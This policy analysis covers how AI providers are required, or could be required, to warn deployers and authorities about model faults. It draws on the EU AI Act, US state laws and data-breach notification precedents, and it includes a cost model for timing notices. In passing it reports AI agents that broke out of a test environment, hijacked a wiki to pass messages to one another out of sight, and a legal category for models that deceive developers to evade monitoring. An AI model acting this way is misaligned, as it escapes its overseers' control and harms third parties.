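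Deployers should be easier to deal with than anonymous bug bounty hunters because they have accounts and contracts and want the product to work. A provider could give them a separate queue and expect fairly few worthless reports. It could send each deployer a reference number, say early on whether others have reported the same fault, and notify the deployer when it has a fix.

The provider also has to let deployers warn their own customers. Anthropic's bounty policy asks reporters not to tell any third party about a vulnerability until the company gives written permission. If this rule is taken literally, a deployer that hears nothing back could never warn its customers. A fixed date after which the deployer may speak would protect those customers and give the provider a reason to answer.

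## What AI laws require and whom they leave out

Companies that tell each other about AI faults mostly do so by choice or because a contract requires it. Several AI laws now require them to report some faults, but usually to a public authority. In the EU and the United States, no AI law in force in December 2026 appears to require a model's provider to warn its customers promptly when it finds a fault. A few duties come close, but most of them will not apply for at least another year.

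In the EU's AI Act, a foundation model is a "general-purpose AI model," and the most capable ones are models "with systemic risk." In the table, the builder is the company that builds a triage tool on a general-purpose model, and the user is the hospital that uses the tool. The Act's high-risk systems include those that screen job applicants and those that serve as safety components of products such as medical devices.

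| Duty | Who must act | Who receives the news | Trigger | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 53(1)(b) | Model provider | Builders | Release of a model, then changes to its documentation | None stated | August 2, 2025 |
| Code of Practice, Measure 1.2 | Providers that signed the Code | A builder that asks | The request | 14 days | August 2, 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 25(2) | Original provider of an AI system | A company that turns it into a high-risk system | The change of use | None stated | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 |
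| AI Act, Article 25(4) | Model supplier and builder of a high-risk system | Mainly the builder | Supply of the model | Set by written agreement | Same |
| AI Act, Article 20 | Builder of a high-risk system | Distributors and users | Reason to think the system breaches the Act | Corrective action immediately; none stated for notice | Same |
| AI Act, Article 26(5) | User of a high-risk system | The builder first, then the importer or distributor and the authority | Serious incident | Immediately | Same |
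| AI Act, Article 55(1)(c) | Provider of a systemic-risk model | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Serious incident | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | August 2, 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Builder of a high-risk system | National authority or AI Office | Serious incident | 2, 10 or 15 days | August 2, 2026, on paper |
| California, SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model | State Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | January 1, 2026 |
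| New York, RAISE Act | Developer of a frontier model | State financial services department | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | January 1, 2027 |

### The EU's new timetable

The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law that entered into force on July 27, postponed most of them to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for systems in regulated products. The European Union said it did so because technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time.

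White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* points out that the delay covers only Chapter III of the Act. Article 73, the duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems, is in Chapter IX, so under the European Union's *Article 113* it has applied since August 2, 2026. But the rules that decide which systems are high-risk are in Chapter III, so Article 73 can hardly bind anyone until those rules apply.

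Many older products may stay outside the rules even then. If a high-risk system is on the market before its start date, the Act will cover it only once its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. It is unclear whether replacing the underlying model with a newer one would count as a significant design change.

### Does up-to-date documentation amount to a warning?

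For most businesses that build on a model, the duty that matters now is in Article 53(1)(b). The provider must write documentation, keep it up to date and make it available to these businesses. The documentation must give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations.

This arguably already includes a duty to warn. If Larkfield, the invented provider, learns that its model drops minus signs in long documents, documentation that omits this limitation is out of date. But the minimum contents listed in the European Commission's *Annex XII* include items such as the release date, license, architecture, input formats and training data, with no item for incidents or known faults. Larkfield could also keep its documentation current by correcting a page on its website, without sending the change to its customers.

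The EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), which providers can sign to show that they comply, requires signatories to update their documentation when the information in it changes, including for new versions of a model, and to keep the old documentation for ten years. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the standard form includes technical specifications, intended uses, datasets and energy consumption. A new fault might not change any of these entries.

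The Code is more useful to a builder that already suspects a problem. If a builder asks for information it needs to understand a model's capabilities and limitations, a signatory must answer within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances. The signatory must publish contact details for these requests. The Code does not limit the requests to direct customers, so a company that uses the model through a cloud platform can ask the developer even if the two have no contract.

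The accounting firm that found the missing minus signs could use this right to ask Larkfield whether it knew about them. A firm that had not noticed any errors would have no reason to ask about them. It could ask generally about known faults every month, but Larkfield might reply that the firm does not need all this information or that some of it is a trade secret.

The right belongs to builders, so a hospital that merely uses a triage tool has to go through the tool's maker. Some builders cannot rely on it either. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model carries systemic risk, and providers of models released before August 2025 do not have to comply until August 2027. GPT-4o is one of these older models, and OpenAI plans to shut it down in January 2027, before the deadline.

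### Duties that come closer

The omnibus added a phrase to Article 25(2) that sounds much more like a requirement to warn. If a company adapts a general-purpose chatbot to screen job applicants, and so turns it into a high-risk system, the chatbot's original provider must cooperate with the company. That cooperation now includes "informing the new providers about known limitations and failure modes." The omnibus also made breaches of this duty subject to fines.

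It is not clear whether the duty covers faults discovered later. It arguably does, because the company must monitor its system for as long as it sells it, and the original provider must supply the information the company needs to meet its obligations. However, the provision sets no deadline, and the provider can avoid the duty altogether by stating clearly that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Such a statement makes sense for a provider that does not want its chatbot used in hiring, but any provider could easily make one just to escape the duty.

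Article 25(4) of the EU AI Act applies directly to companies that supply models for high-risk systems. The supplier and the builder must agree in writing on the information and assistance the builder needs to comply with the Act. The agreement could cover incident notices, but the article does not require it to. The article exempts most free and open-source components but not general-purpose models, and it is hard to see how a company that posts such a model for anyone to download could sign an agreement with every builder.

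Article 20 is the clearest duty to warn customers. A builder that has reason to think its high-risk system breaches the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and must inform distributors and, where applicable, users. The hospital would therefore hear from the maker of its triage tool. But the article does not bind the company whose model caused the problem, and an error in a model's answers will not always put the tool in breach of the Act.

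News traveling the other way meets the same obstacle. Under Article 26(5), a hospital that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the tool's builder, then the importer or distributor and the authority. The Act contains no equivalent duty for the builder to tell the model's provider. Under the Code, signatories are asked to make it easier for builders, users and others to report serious incidents to them or to the authorities. A signatory should therefore have a channel for such reports, but no builder has to use it. If a fault in the model caused the incident, the provider may never learn of it, leaving the same fault in other tools built on that model.

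The EU's product-security law, the Cyber Resilience Act, goes further. It requires manufacturers to tell affected users about certain attacks and vulnerabilities, and to send authorities the reports described in ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026). Lawmakers could have written a similar requirement for model providers.

### Reports to the AI Office

Providers of systemic-risk models have to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the standard in Article 55(1)(c), which is "without undue delay." The Code turns this into deadlines for its signatories:

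| What the model led to | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The period begins when the provider first knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. The provider must then send an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

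These deadlines would not have sped up disclosure much in the Hugging Face case. The five-day limit would have fallen on July 25, 2026, and OpenAI had told both Hugging Face and the public by July 21. The long delay came before OpenAI understood what its agents had done.

The Commission published a template for these reports on November 4, 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* explains that its fields follow the Code. Under the Code, a report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the root cause and the provider's response, along with any related patterns, such as near misses. As act legal notes, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. But the Code's list does not include whether the provider has warned the businesses that use the model. Adding a field for this would take little work, and a provider that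 had told nobody would have to give the authority a reason.

The Commission is less far along with high-risk systems. It released draft guidance and a separate reporting template in September 2025 (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). In *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance*, Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from August 2026, but it does not seem to have appeared, perhaps because the high-risk rules were delayed.

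### What the first reports showed

On September 5, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki, and it has filed a report on the incident with the Commission. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says the agents had passed messages to one another on the wiki for two months, in roughly 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered the activity. The Commission confirmed that it had received a report but would not say when, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI filed it without undue delay.

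It is also unclear whether OpenAI had to file at all, since nobody has shown that the agents caused measurable harm. OpenAI filed no formal report on another case, the RubyGems incident. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the AI Office knew about that incident and was in touch with OpenAI, and that the Act is unclear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. OpenAI may have had good reasons for treating the two cases differently, but a business building on its models could not have predicted which one would lead to a report.

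Another dispute is whether the duties in Article 55 cover models that a company uses only internally. The Next Web describes those duties as starting when a provider puts a model on the market, and OpenAI said that an unreleased research model was chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach. The Code points to a wider reading, because signatories promise to track serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle." Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, argues that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI did inform the AI Office about the breach. But the breach also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not just an internal prototype, so a case with only unreleased models would be harder to decide. The answer matters to deployers because an internal model's bad behavior may reappear in the next version they buy.

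These questions may soon get an official answer. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on the first attempt to enforce the rules. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the conduct of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Constantin (2026) in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. Since August, the Commission has been able to fine model providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In November it asked both companies for more information on the number of incidents, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Deployers may never see the companies' answers.

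### American state laws

As of July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to Wei and Heim. California passed SB 53 that September. Since January 2026, the law has required companies that train frontier models, the largest and most capable ones, to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

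New York amended its RAISE Act to resemble California's law, but with a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents. That is shorter than the EU Code's limit for most incidents, but the Code allows only two days after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The Code also covers more kinds of incident, which probably matters more than a few days' difference. FoxxeLabs' *New York's AI Safety Reporting Law Sets Benchmark* nonetheless presents New York's limit as stricter than anything in Europe.

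Illinois has a similar law, SB 315. Arnold and Llerena explain that all three states use the same definition of a critical safety incident, and that three of its four categories require actual harm. The fourth applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the Hugging Face breach met all these conditions. OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment, but it was unclear whether they had tried to hide this, and the damage was far from catastrophic.

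They also object that a report is meant to start an investigation, but a company often cannot tell whether a model was being deceptive until it has investigated. This objection is strong because a developer that is unsure can conclude that it has nothing to report, and no outsider will have the evidence to disagree.

The state laws require reports to include little more than the date and a short summary, and the reports go to a state agency, so even a complete one would tell deployers little. California also requires developers to publish information about a new model when they release it, which helps a business choose a model but does not alert it to faults found after release. None of the three laws appears to cover an ordinary jailbreak or a decline in the quality of answers.

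No federal law appears to set a national standard for these reports or override the states' rules. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law.

### When no single company can see the whole incident

Laws that apply only after harm has occurred work best when one company can see both what the model did and what happened afterwards. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when the evidence is spread across several organizations. They wrote eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response and applied them to ten cases, asking what evidence would have been available at each point. Five cases qualified for escalation, two qualified for a lower-level alert, and three were discarded.

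A recurring problem was that a developer can see a dangerous event without learning its result. For example, it may see its model help someone with a weapon, but any injury happens elsewhere, and the people who deal with it have no access to the conversation. If the law requires confirmed harm, the developer does not know that a report is due. Gomez and colleagues therefore recommend requiring immediate escalation for a few kinds of event, such as the theft of a model's weights, whether or not anyone has been hurt. Similarly, public health rules require countries to report any case of smallpox.

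The evidence can also be divided among developers. Ten minor incidents at ten companies may have the same cause, but each company sees only one. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Anthropic studied 1.5 million conversations and found a severe potential for "disempowerment" in fewer than one in 1,000. The two companies measured different but overlapping things, so nobody can combine their figures or tell whether the problem is growing across the industry.

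Pooling the developers' data would not solve everything. In a case involving Russian influence campaigns, intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors pieced together what happened from evidence outside the AI companies' systems.

Gomez and colleagues applied their own criteria to the ten cases but did not apply the AI Act or SB 53 to them, so their conclusions about those laws come mainly from reading the texts. Other assessors might also have classified some cases differently. Despite these limits, the same split exists between providers and deployers, such as the clinic whose chatbot gave a patient the wrong dose. SB 53 and Article 55 put the duty to report entirely on the developer, which in such a case has the less useful half of the evidence.

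### Should the news go through an authority?

Involving an authority has several advantages. It can compare reports from competitors that would not show them to each other, which is necessary when the evidence is scattered among them. It can keep a dangerous jailbreak secret more easily than thousands of customers can. It can also reach companies the provider has never heard of by issuing a public alert, as US agencies did in December 2026 when Anthropic and OpenAI told them about weaknesses in cryptography. A provider that would prefer to say nothing cannot simply ignore a regulator. EU product-safety law lets authorities order a company to alert the users at risk, and the omnibus gave the AI Office this power over many systems that a company builds on its own model.

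This power is optional, however, and the laws have few provisions for passing reports on to the businesses at risk. The omnibus requires the AI Office to promptly forward reports about the high-risk systems it supervises to a national authority, rather than to those businesses. Arnold and Llerena point out that the AI Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with foreign governments, and that some American states restrict what their own agencies may pass on. They want governments to be able to send information to vulnerable companies, since most of the work has already been done once a report exists.

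Warning customers through an authority is also slow. The authority has to read the report, ask questions and decide what it may reveal, and it does not have the provider's customer list. Within an hour, Larkfield could email every customer that used the faulty version. If it told only an authority, the authority would probably have to ask Larkfield for the addresses.

The arguments for reporting to authorities are therefore good ones, but they do not justify leaving customers out. The two kinds of notice also need different thresholds. A regulator could not do much with thousands of reports about missing minus signs, so lawmakers were right to require reports only of more serious incidents. An accounting firm, however, would want to know about missing minus signs the same day, and it would still not hear about them if lawmakers only added customers to the recipients of serious-incident reports.

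## How soon to give notice: the evidence from data breaches

An accounting firm would want to hear about missing minus signs the same day, but the provider may need several days to work out how often they occur and when they began. Companies that lose personal data must also choose between warning people quickly and warning them accurately, and lawmakers have regulated that choice for more than twenty years.

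The event that starts the clock can matter more than the number of hours or days allowed, though debates about these rules tend to focus on the number. Suppose a listed company notices strange logins on Monday, confirms on Thursday that someone has copied customer records, and decides the following Wednesday that the theft matters to investors. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), it probably has until Sunday to tell the authority. Under US securities rules, it has until the Tuesday after its decision to tell investors, nine days after the GDPR deadline.

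### What starts each clock

Under the GDPR, a "controller" decides why and how to use personal data, and a "processor" handles the data for the controller. Under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, a "business associate" is a supplier to a hospital or insurer. NIS2 is an EU directive on the security of important services such as energy, hospitals and cloud computing.

| Rule | Who tells whom | What starts the clock | Time limit |
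|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33(1) | Controller tells the data protection authority | Awareness of a breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours |
| GDPR, Article 33(2) | Processor tells the controller | Awareness of any breach | "Without undue delay" |
| US bank rule | Bank tells its federal regulator | Determining that a serious incident has occurred | 36 hours |
| US bank rule | Service provider tells the bank | Determining that an incident has disrupted a service for four hours or more, or is likely to | As soon as possible |
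| HIPAA | Business associate tells the hospital or insurer | The day it knew of the breach, or would have known with reasonable diligence | Without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days |
| SEC Form 8-K | Listed company tells investors | Determining that an incident is material | Four business days |
| NIS2 | Operator tells the national authority or response team | Awareness of a significant incident | 24 hours, then 72 hours, then a final report a month later |
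| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Manufacturer tells the national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Awareness of an actively exploited vulnerability or a severe incident | 24 hours, then 72 hours, then a final report |

"Awareness" comes later than the first suspicion. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy authorities, considers a controller aware once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data, and allows a short investigation beforehand. The bank rule's "determining" comes later still. The US regulators who issued that rule in 2021 accepted that a bank may need time to decide how serious an incident is. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires companies to decide whether an incident is material without unreasonable delay, because a company could otherwise postpone the deadline by putting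 off the decision.

HIPAA is the only one of these laws that explicitly starts the notice period when a company should have known of a breach through reasonable diligence. This would matter in a case like OpenAI's, where staff had seen warning signs weeks before the company understood what its agents were doing. A reasonable-diligence rule gives a regulator grounds to object to such a delay, which a rule based on awareness does little to address. But the regulator can only judge diligence afterwards, so an engineer who gets a puzzling alert cannot tell from the rule whether to warn customers that night.

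The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties began on September 11, 2026. ComplexDiscovery quotes the law's definition of an actively exploited vulnerability, which requires "reliable evidence" that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. A manufacturer that finds a dangerous flaw before any attacker does is therefore not subject to the law's 24-hour reporting deadline. Exploitation is a sensible trigger for reports to authorities, which would otherwise have to read about every bug, but it would be a poor trigger for warnings to customers, who can still avoid the harm before an attack.

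### Duties between suppliers and customers

The rules on suppliers are the closest models for AI, because a deployer is in roughly the same position as a bank whose software supplier has failed. The most useful is the bank rule, which requires a service provider to contact at least one person the bank has named in advance. If the bank has named nobody, the provider must contact the bank's chief executive and chief information officer, or two people with similar responsibilities. This avoids sending a warning to an employee who has left.

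The provider only has to judge whether its own service is disrupted. The bank then decides whether the problem is serious enough to report to the regulator. A model provider could likewise measure how often its model fails and leave deployers to judge the harm.

The regulators' first draft was stricter. It would have required a service provider to tell two people at each bank as soon as it believed in good faith that an incident could disrupt a service for four hours. The final version requires the provider to tell only one contact, and only once it has "determined" the facts. This change probably reduced false alarms but delayed warnings.

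The four-hour threshold suits outages better than wrong answers. A model that is down for five hours clearly meets it, but it is hard to say whether a model that drops a minus sign in 4.2% of long documents has been "disrupted". A threshold for AI faults would have to combine the failure rate with the possible harm. One wrong medicine dose in a thousand would justify a warning sooner than one clumsy sentence in ten.

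The GDPR gives processors a broad duty to notify controllers of data breaches but specifies little about what the notice must contain. The European Data Protection Board advises processors to notify promptly, without first assessing the risk, and to send details later. However, the Board generally considers a controller aware of a breach only once the processor has told it, so the controller's 72 hours start then, however long the processor took. A processor can also satisfy Article 33(2) with a message too vague to act on, although the GDPR separately requires it to help the controller. A deadline for the first message would have changed little in the Mixpanel breach, where OpenAI spent most of the delay waiting for the affected data.

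HIPAA's deadlines can add up in the same way. A supplier has up to 60 days to tell a hospital, and the hospital usually has another 60 to tell patients. Change Healthcare, a company that processes medical claims, discovered a ransomware attack on February 21, 2024, and began sending formal notices to customers on June 20, four months later. Hospitals already knew about the attack from the outage, but they still needed to know whose records the attackers had taken. A long deadline is a bad model for reporting AI faults, because a fault can affect thousands of answers a day.

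NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act also require some notices to customers. Under NIS2, an operator must, where applicable, tell customers what they can do about a significant cyber threat that may affect them, even if it has not yet caused an incident. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to tell affected users about an exploited vulnerability and any steps they can take. If the manufacturer does not inform them in time, the national response team may do so. Neither law sets a deadline in hours for these notices, although both do for reports to authorities.

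That backup would be valuable for open-weight models, whose developers often can't identify their users. But the European Commission explains that a national team may also delay passing a report to its counterparts abroad if it has justified security grounds. A warning that depends on authorities can therefore be late even when the delay is justified.

### A possible fourth day under the GDPR

The EU may soon relax the best-known of these deadlines. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving controllers 96 hours instead of 72 to notify the authority, and requiring a report only when a breach is likely to create a high risk for people. Controllers must now report every breach unless it is unlikely to create any risk. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the member states backed both changes on October 21, 2026, and the European Parliament expects to settle its position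 in February 2027. The 72-hour rule remains in force until the institutions agree on a final text.

The member states seem to have changed their minds about the deadline. A draft that the Council of the EU (2026) circulated in May appears to have gone back to 72 hours, while its June draft, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), allows 96. Both drafts kept the higher threshold.

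A lawyer at White & Case (2026) expects the extra day to make very little difference to most companies, because their first reports will contain few details either way. Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* (2026) suggests that the change to the reporting threshold is likely to matter more, since some breaches would no longer have to be reported. The EU's data protection authorities support both changes and think they would reduce paperwork without weakening protection.

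British figures suggest that a low reporting threshold brings in many reports of everyday mistakes. Heaton (2026), in *Record breach reports to the ICO*, writes that UK organizations reported 4,604 breaches to the regulator between July and September 2026, a record for a single quarter. Attacks caused only 1,371 of them. The rest were mistakes such as emails sent to the wrong person. A regulator may reasonably prefer to receive fewer reports of such mistakes, but it would lose some of the minor cases that could reveal a pattern.

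Under the June draft, a processor would still have to tell its customer about every breach without undue delay, but the customer would have to report only the dangerous ones. AI rules could use the same arrangement.

### What the studies found

The best-known study of breach laws is Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti's *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011). US states adopted these laws in different years, so the study compares the change in identity theft after each law with the trend in states that had not yet passed one. Using complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009, it estimates that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by an average of 6.1%.

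This is a sensible design with imperfect data. Most victims never complain to the commission, and those who do often don't know how the thief got their details. A law may also make people more aware of identity theft and so more likely to complain, which would hide part of its benefit. Many companies that had to notify customers in one state notified them everywhere, which would also make the effect look smaller. *More Than a Suspect* (Bisogni and Asghari, 2020) covered a longer period, 2005 to 2017, and again found that the laws slightly reduced identity theft.

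Both studies compare having a law with not having one. Most early laws required notice without unreasonable delay rather than within a set number of days, so the results cannot show whether 30 days is better than 60, let alone whether 24 hours is better than 72. The laws may also work by encouraging companies to protect data better, in which case the speed of the notice would matter less.

The security company Redscan used a freedom of information request to get data on 182 breaches that British businesses reported in the year before the GDPR took effect. On average, a business took 60 days to discover a breach and another 21 to report it. The slowest took 142 days to report. If every business had met the GDPR's 72-hour limit, the average total would have fallen only from about 81 days to 63. The sample is small and covers only a few industries, and Redscan sells breach-detection services.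 But the pattern matches most of the AI incidents, in which the longest delay came before the company understood the problem.

No published study appears to isolate the effect of a particular deadline on how soon companies give notice, or on how much harm their customers suffer. A fair test would compare similar companies before and after a change in the deadline. Washington State shortened its deadline from 45 days to 30 in March 2020, but it widened the definition of personal information at the same time, and the pandemic began that month. New York introduced a 30-day deadline in December 2024 and California did so in January 2026, which may eventually allow better comparisons.

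Some companies also avoid giving notice at all. *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compared attacks that companies disclosed themselves with attacks that outsiders later revealed. Share prices fell by about 0.7% after the attacks companies disclosed and 3.6% after those outsiders revealed, which suggests that companies tend to hide the worse attacks. Part of the larger fall may reflect investors' anger at the concealment. But if companies do tend to hide the worse attacks, studies of reported breaches leave out many of the longest delays.

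### Early notices that say too little

A short deadline can lead companies to report breaches unnecessarily. In September 2018, less than four months after the GDPR took effect, Britain's deputy information commissioner said his office was receiving about 500 calls a week about breaches, and roughly a third of them fell below the threshold for reporting. Some reports were also incomplete. Companies may still have been learning the new rule, so these early figures probably overstate the lasting problem.

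The SEC had similar trouble after its four-day rule took effect in December 2023. Out of caution, several companies used the new section of the form for incidents they had not yet judged to be material. In May 2024 an SEC official asked companies to put such announcements elsewhere, because investors could otherwise confuse them with announcements of material incidents.

A wrong reassurance can do more damage than a false alarm. In October 2023 the identity company Okta told business customers that a breach of its support system had not affected them unless Okta had contacted them directly. In November it announced that the intruder had downloaded the names and email addresses of nearly everyone who used that system. Customers who believed the first message had spent weeks without watching for fraudulent emails. If Okta had written that it was still checking who was affected, the early notice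 would not have harmed these customers.

Good evidence shows that people ignore many breach notices, but there is less evidence that they do so because they receive too many. Ablon and colleagues (2016), at the research organization RAND, surveyed about 2,000 American adults and found that 44% of those who recalled a recent notice had already known about the breach. Only 11% stopped dealing with the company. People may ignore notices partly because of how they are written. Zou and colleagues (2019) examined 161 notices in *You 'Might' Be Affected* and found them long and hard to read, with little advice on which steps to take first.

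Deployers may start to ignore warnings if they receive too many. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors dismissed between 49% and 96% of the drug-safety alerts on their computers. Doctors were right to dismiss many of these alerts, and they see far more of them than a deployer would receive from its model provider. A provider should worry about this fatigue if it sends three warnings a week, but not much if it sends three a year.

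*The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric and colleagues, 2014) reports the most relevant experiment for deployers, though it concerned a severe flaw in software that secures web traffic rather than personal data. Three weeks after the flaw made headlines worldwide, the researchers scanned the internet for servers that still had it and randomly divided the operators into two groups. They emailed one group first. In the following days, operators in that group patched 39.5% of their servers, compared with 26.8% in the group not yet emailed.

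Operators were assigned at random, so this is strong evidence that a direct warning can work even after wide publicity. Even so, most operators in the first group had still not acted. The experiment tested whether a notice helps, not how soon after discovery it should arrive. A patch was also already available, whereas a model provider often has to warn people before it has a fix.

### An illustrative model of waiting

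A simple calculation with invented figures can show how the harm from waiting and the harm from mistaken warnings interact. Suppose a provider first suspects a fault at time zero and sends its notice t hours later. Each hour of waiting does harm h, because customers keep relying on bad output. A mistaken warning does harm F, for example because customers switch off a product that was working. The chance of a mistake falls as the provider investigates, and equals e^(−t/τ), where τ (tau) measures how slowly the uncertainty clears up. After τ hours, the chance of a mistake is about 37%.

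The expected cost is therefore ht + Fe^(−t/τ). Waiting is worthwhile as long as another hour of investigation saves more in mistakes than it costs in harm. The two balance when h = (F/τ)e^(−t/τ), so the best time to send the notice is

t* = τ ln(F/(hτ)).

If F is no larger than hτ, the provider should send it immediately. With τ = 24 hours, h = $500 and F = $50,000, the best time is about 34 hours. The costs at other times are as follows:

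| Notice sent after | Cost of waiting | Expected cost of a mistake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | $0 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 34 hours | $17,000 | $12,100 | $29,100 |
| 72 hours | $36,000 | $2,500 | $38,500 |
| 96 hours | $48,000 | $900 | $48,900 |

In this example, a provider that waits the full 96 hours does barely better than one that sends a warning without checking anything. The timing depends only on the ratio of F to h, so the number of customers doesn't affect it if having more customers raises F and h by the same factor.

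Deadlines also help in the model because customers bear most of the harm from waiting, while the provider bears much of the embarrassment of a mistake. If the provider counts only a tenth of its customers' losses but all of F, it does best by waiting about 90 hours. A 72-hour limit would improve on that, though it would still allow more than twice the ideal delay.

### Sending the notice in stages

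The provider can also reduce the cost of a mistake by marking its first message as provisional and recommending a precaution that customers can easily reverse. If this cuts the cost of a mistake to $15,000, the best time to give notice falls to about 5 hours, and the total expected cost roughly halves, from $29,100 to $14,700. Staged notice is worthwhile in this example as long as the later messages cost less than the $14,400 it saves.

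Several laws already allow or require reporting in stages. The GDPR lets controllers supply information in phases, and the SEC lets companies amend their filings. NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act require an early warning, a fuller notification and a final report. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the final report on a vulnerability is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, so a manufacturer does not have to explain everything while it is still repairing the product.

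Larkfield, the invented provider, could use three stages for its missing minus signs:

| Stage | What Larkfield knows | What it sends |
|---|---|---|
| First few hours | It has reproduced the fault in 11 long documents | The version involved, a plain statement that the rate and start date are unknown, advice to check negative amounts by hand, and the time of the next update |
| Next day | It has tested 2,000 documents | The failure rate, the dates, the unaffected versions and a workaround |
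| After the repair | It knows the cause and has checked the fix on every platform | What went wrong, when each platform received the fix, and which past outputs to process again |

The first message must still be useful. If it is so vague that customers can prevent only half of the harm, sending it an hour earlier saves $250 instead of $500, and the best time to send it moves from 5 hours to about 22. A provider that can say only that it is "investigating reports of an issue" may do better to wait until it can name the version.

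Staged notice also creates a legal worry. Chatzitheodorou warns in *Four clocks, one incident* that a single incident can now trigger four EU notification deadlines, and that the first filing may become the official record against which regulators judge the company's later statements. A cautious lawyer will therefore want the first message to contain as little as possible. Regulators could help by stating that they will not treat an honest correction as evidence of an earlier lie.

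### What the model leaves out

The 5-hour result rests on the unrealistic assumption that a warning sent at time zero is certain to be mistaken. Even at 5 hours, the chance of a mistake is still 80%. That may be acceptable if the mistake is a start date that is wrong by a day, but customers would soon stop reading warnings if four out of five concerned faults that did not exist. If the initial chance of a mistake is only 50%, the ordinary notice should go out after about 18 hours and the provisional one immediately. Provisional notices should therefore go out earlier than ordinary ones under either assumption, but the exact hours are unreliable.

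Each false alarm may also make customers less likely to act on the next one, which a model of a single incident leaves out. For a jailbreak, the notice can help attackers, so the harm may rise after the provider sends it. Harm can also build up unevenly. An AI model that gives wrong medicine doses may injure someone in the first hour, while a payroll product may do no damage until the end of the month. Information also tends to arrive in jumps. If a test will finish on Thursday morning, a provider deciding on Wednesday night has a good reason to wait for the result, but not to wait until Friday.

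The biggest omission is the time before anyone suspects a fault. A deadline that starts when the provider recognizes a fault would not have shortened the weeks of complaints before Anthropic recognized its infrastructure bugs. For model faults, it might be better to start the clock when the provider reproduces the fault or when a set number of customers report the same symptoms within a few days, whichever comes first. Customer reports could then start the clock even if the provider still thought they were ordinary noise. This would cause some unnecessary notices. A provider could also avoid the customer-report trigger by never comparing complaints, so the rule would have to require it to keep a searchable record of them.

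## Sharing through industry exchanges

A provider that compares its own customers' complaints can find a fault that no single customer could have proved. But it cannot see complaints from its competitors' customers, so it may mistake a jailbreak that works on every company's models for a problem of its own. Other industries handle this through Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs), member bodies that collect warnings from competing firms and pass them on. The US government began encouraging industries to form ISACs in 1998, and the banking, hospital and electricity industries each have one.

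### From one bank's report to an industry alert

FS-ISAC, the financial industry's nonprofit exchange, dates from 1999. Its members hold more than $100 trillion in assets and operate in about 75 countries. Larger members pay higher dues. FS-ISAC vets applicants because attackers could otherwise join and read the warnings.

Suppose a member bank receives invoices that carry new malware. Its security team gives FS-ISAC the senders' addresses, a digital fingerprint of the file and a description of what the malware does. The bank can submit this report under its name or anonymously. FS-ISAC's analysts remove anything that would identify the bank or its customers, compare the report with others and judge how serious the threat is. They then send members an alert with advice. Because the addresses and the fingerprint are in a standard machine-readable format, another bank's software can block the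 invoices before an employee opens one.

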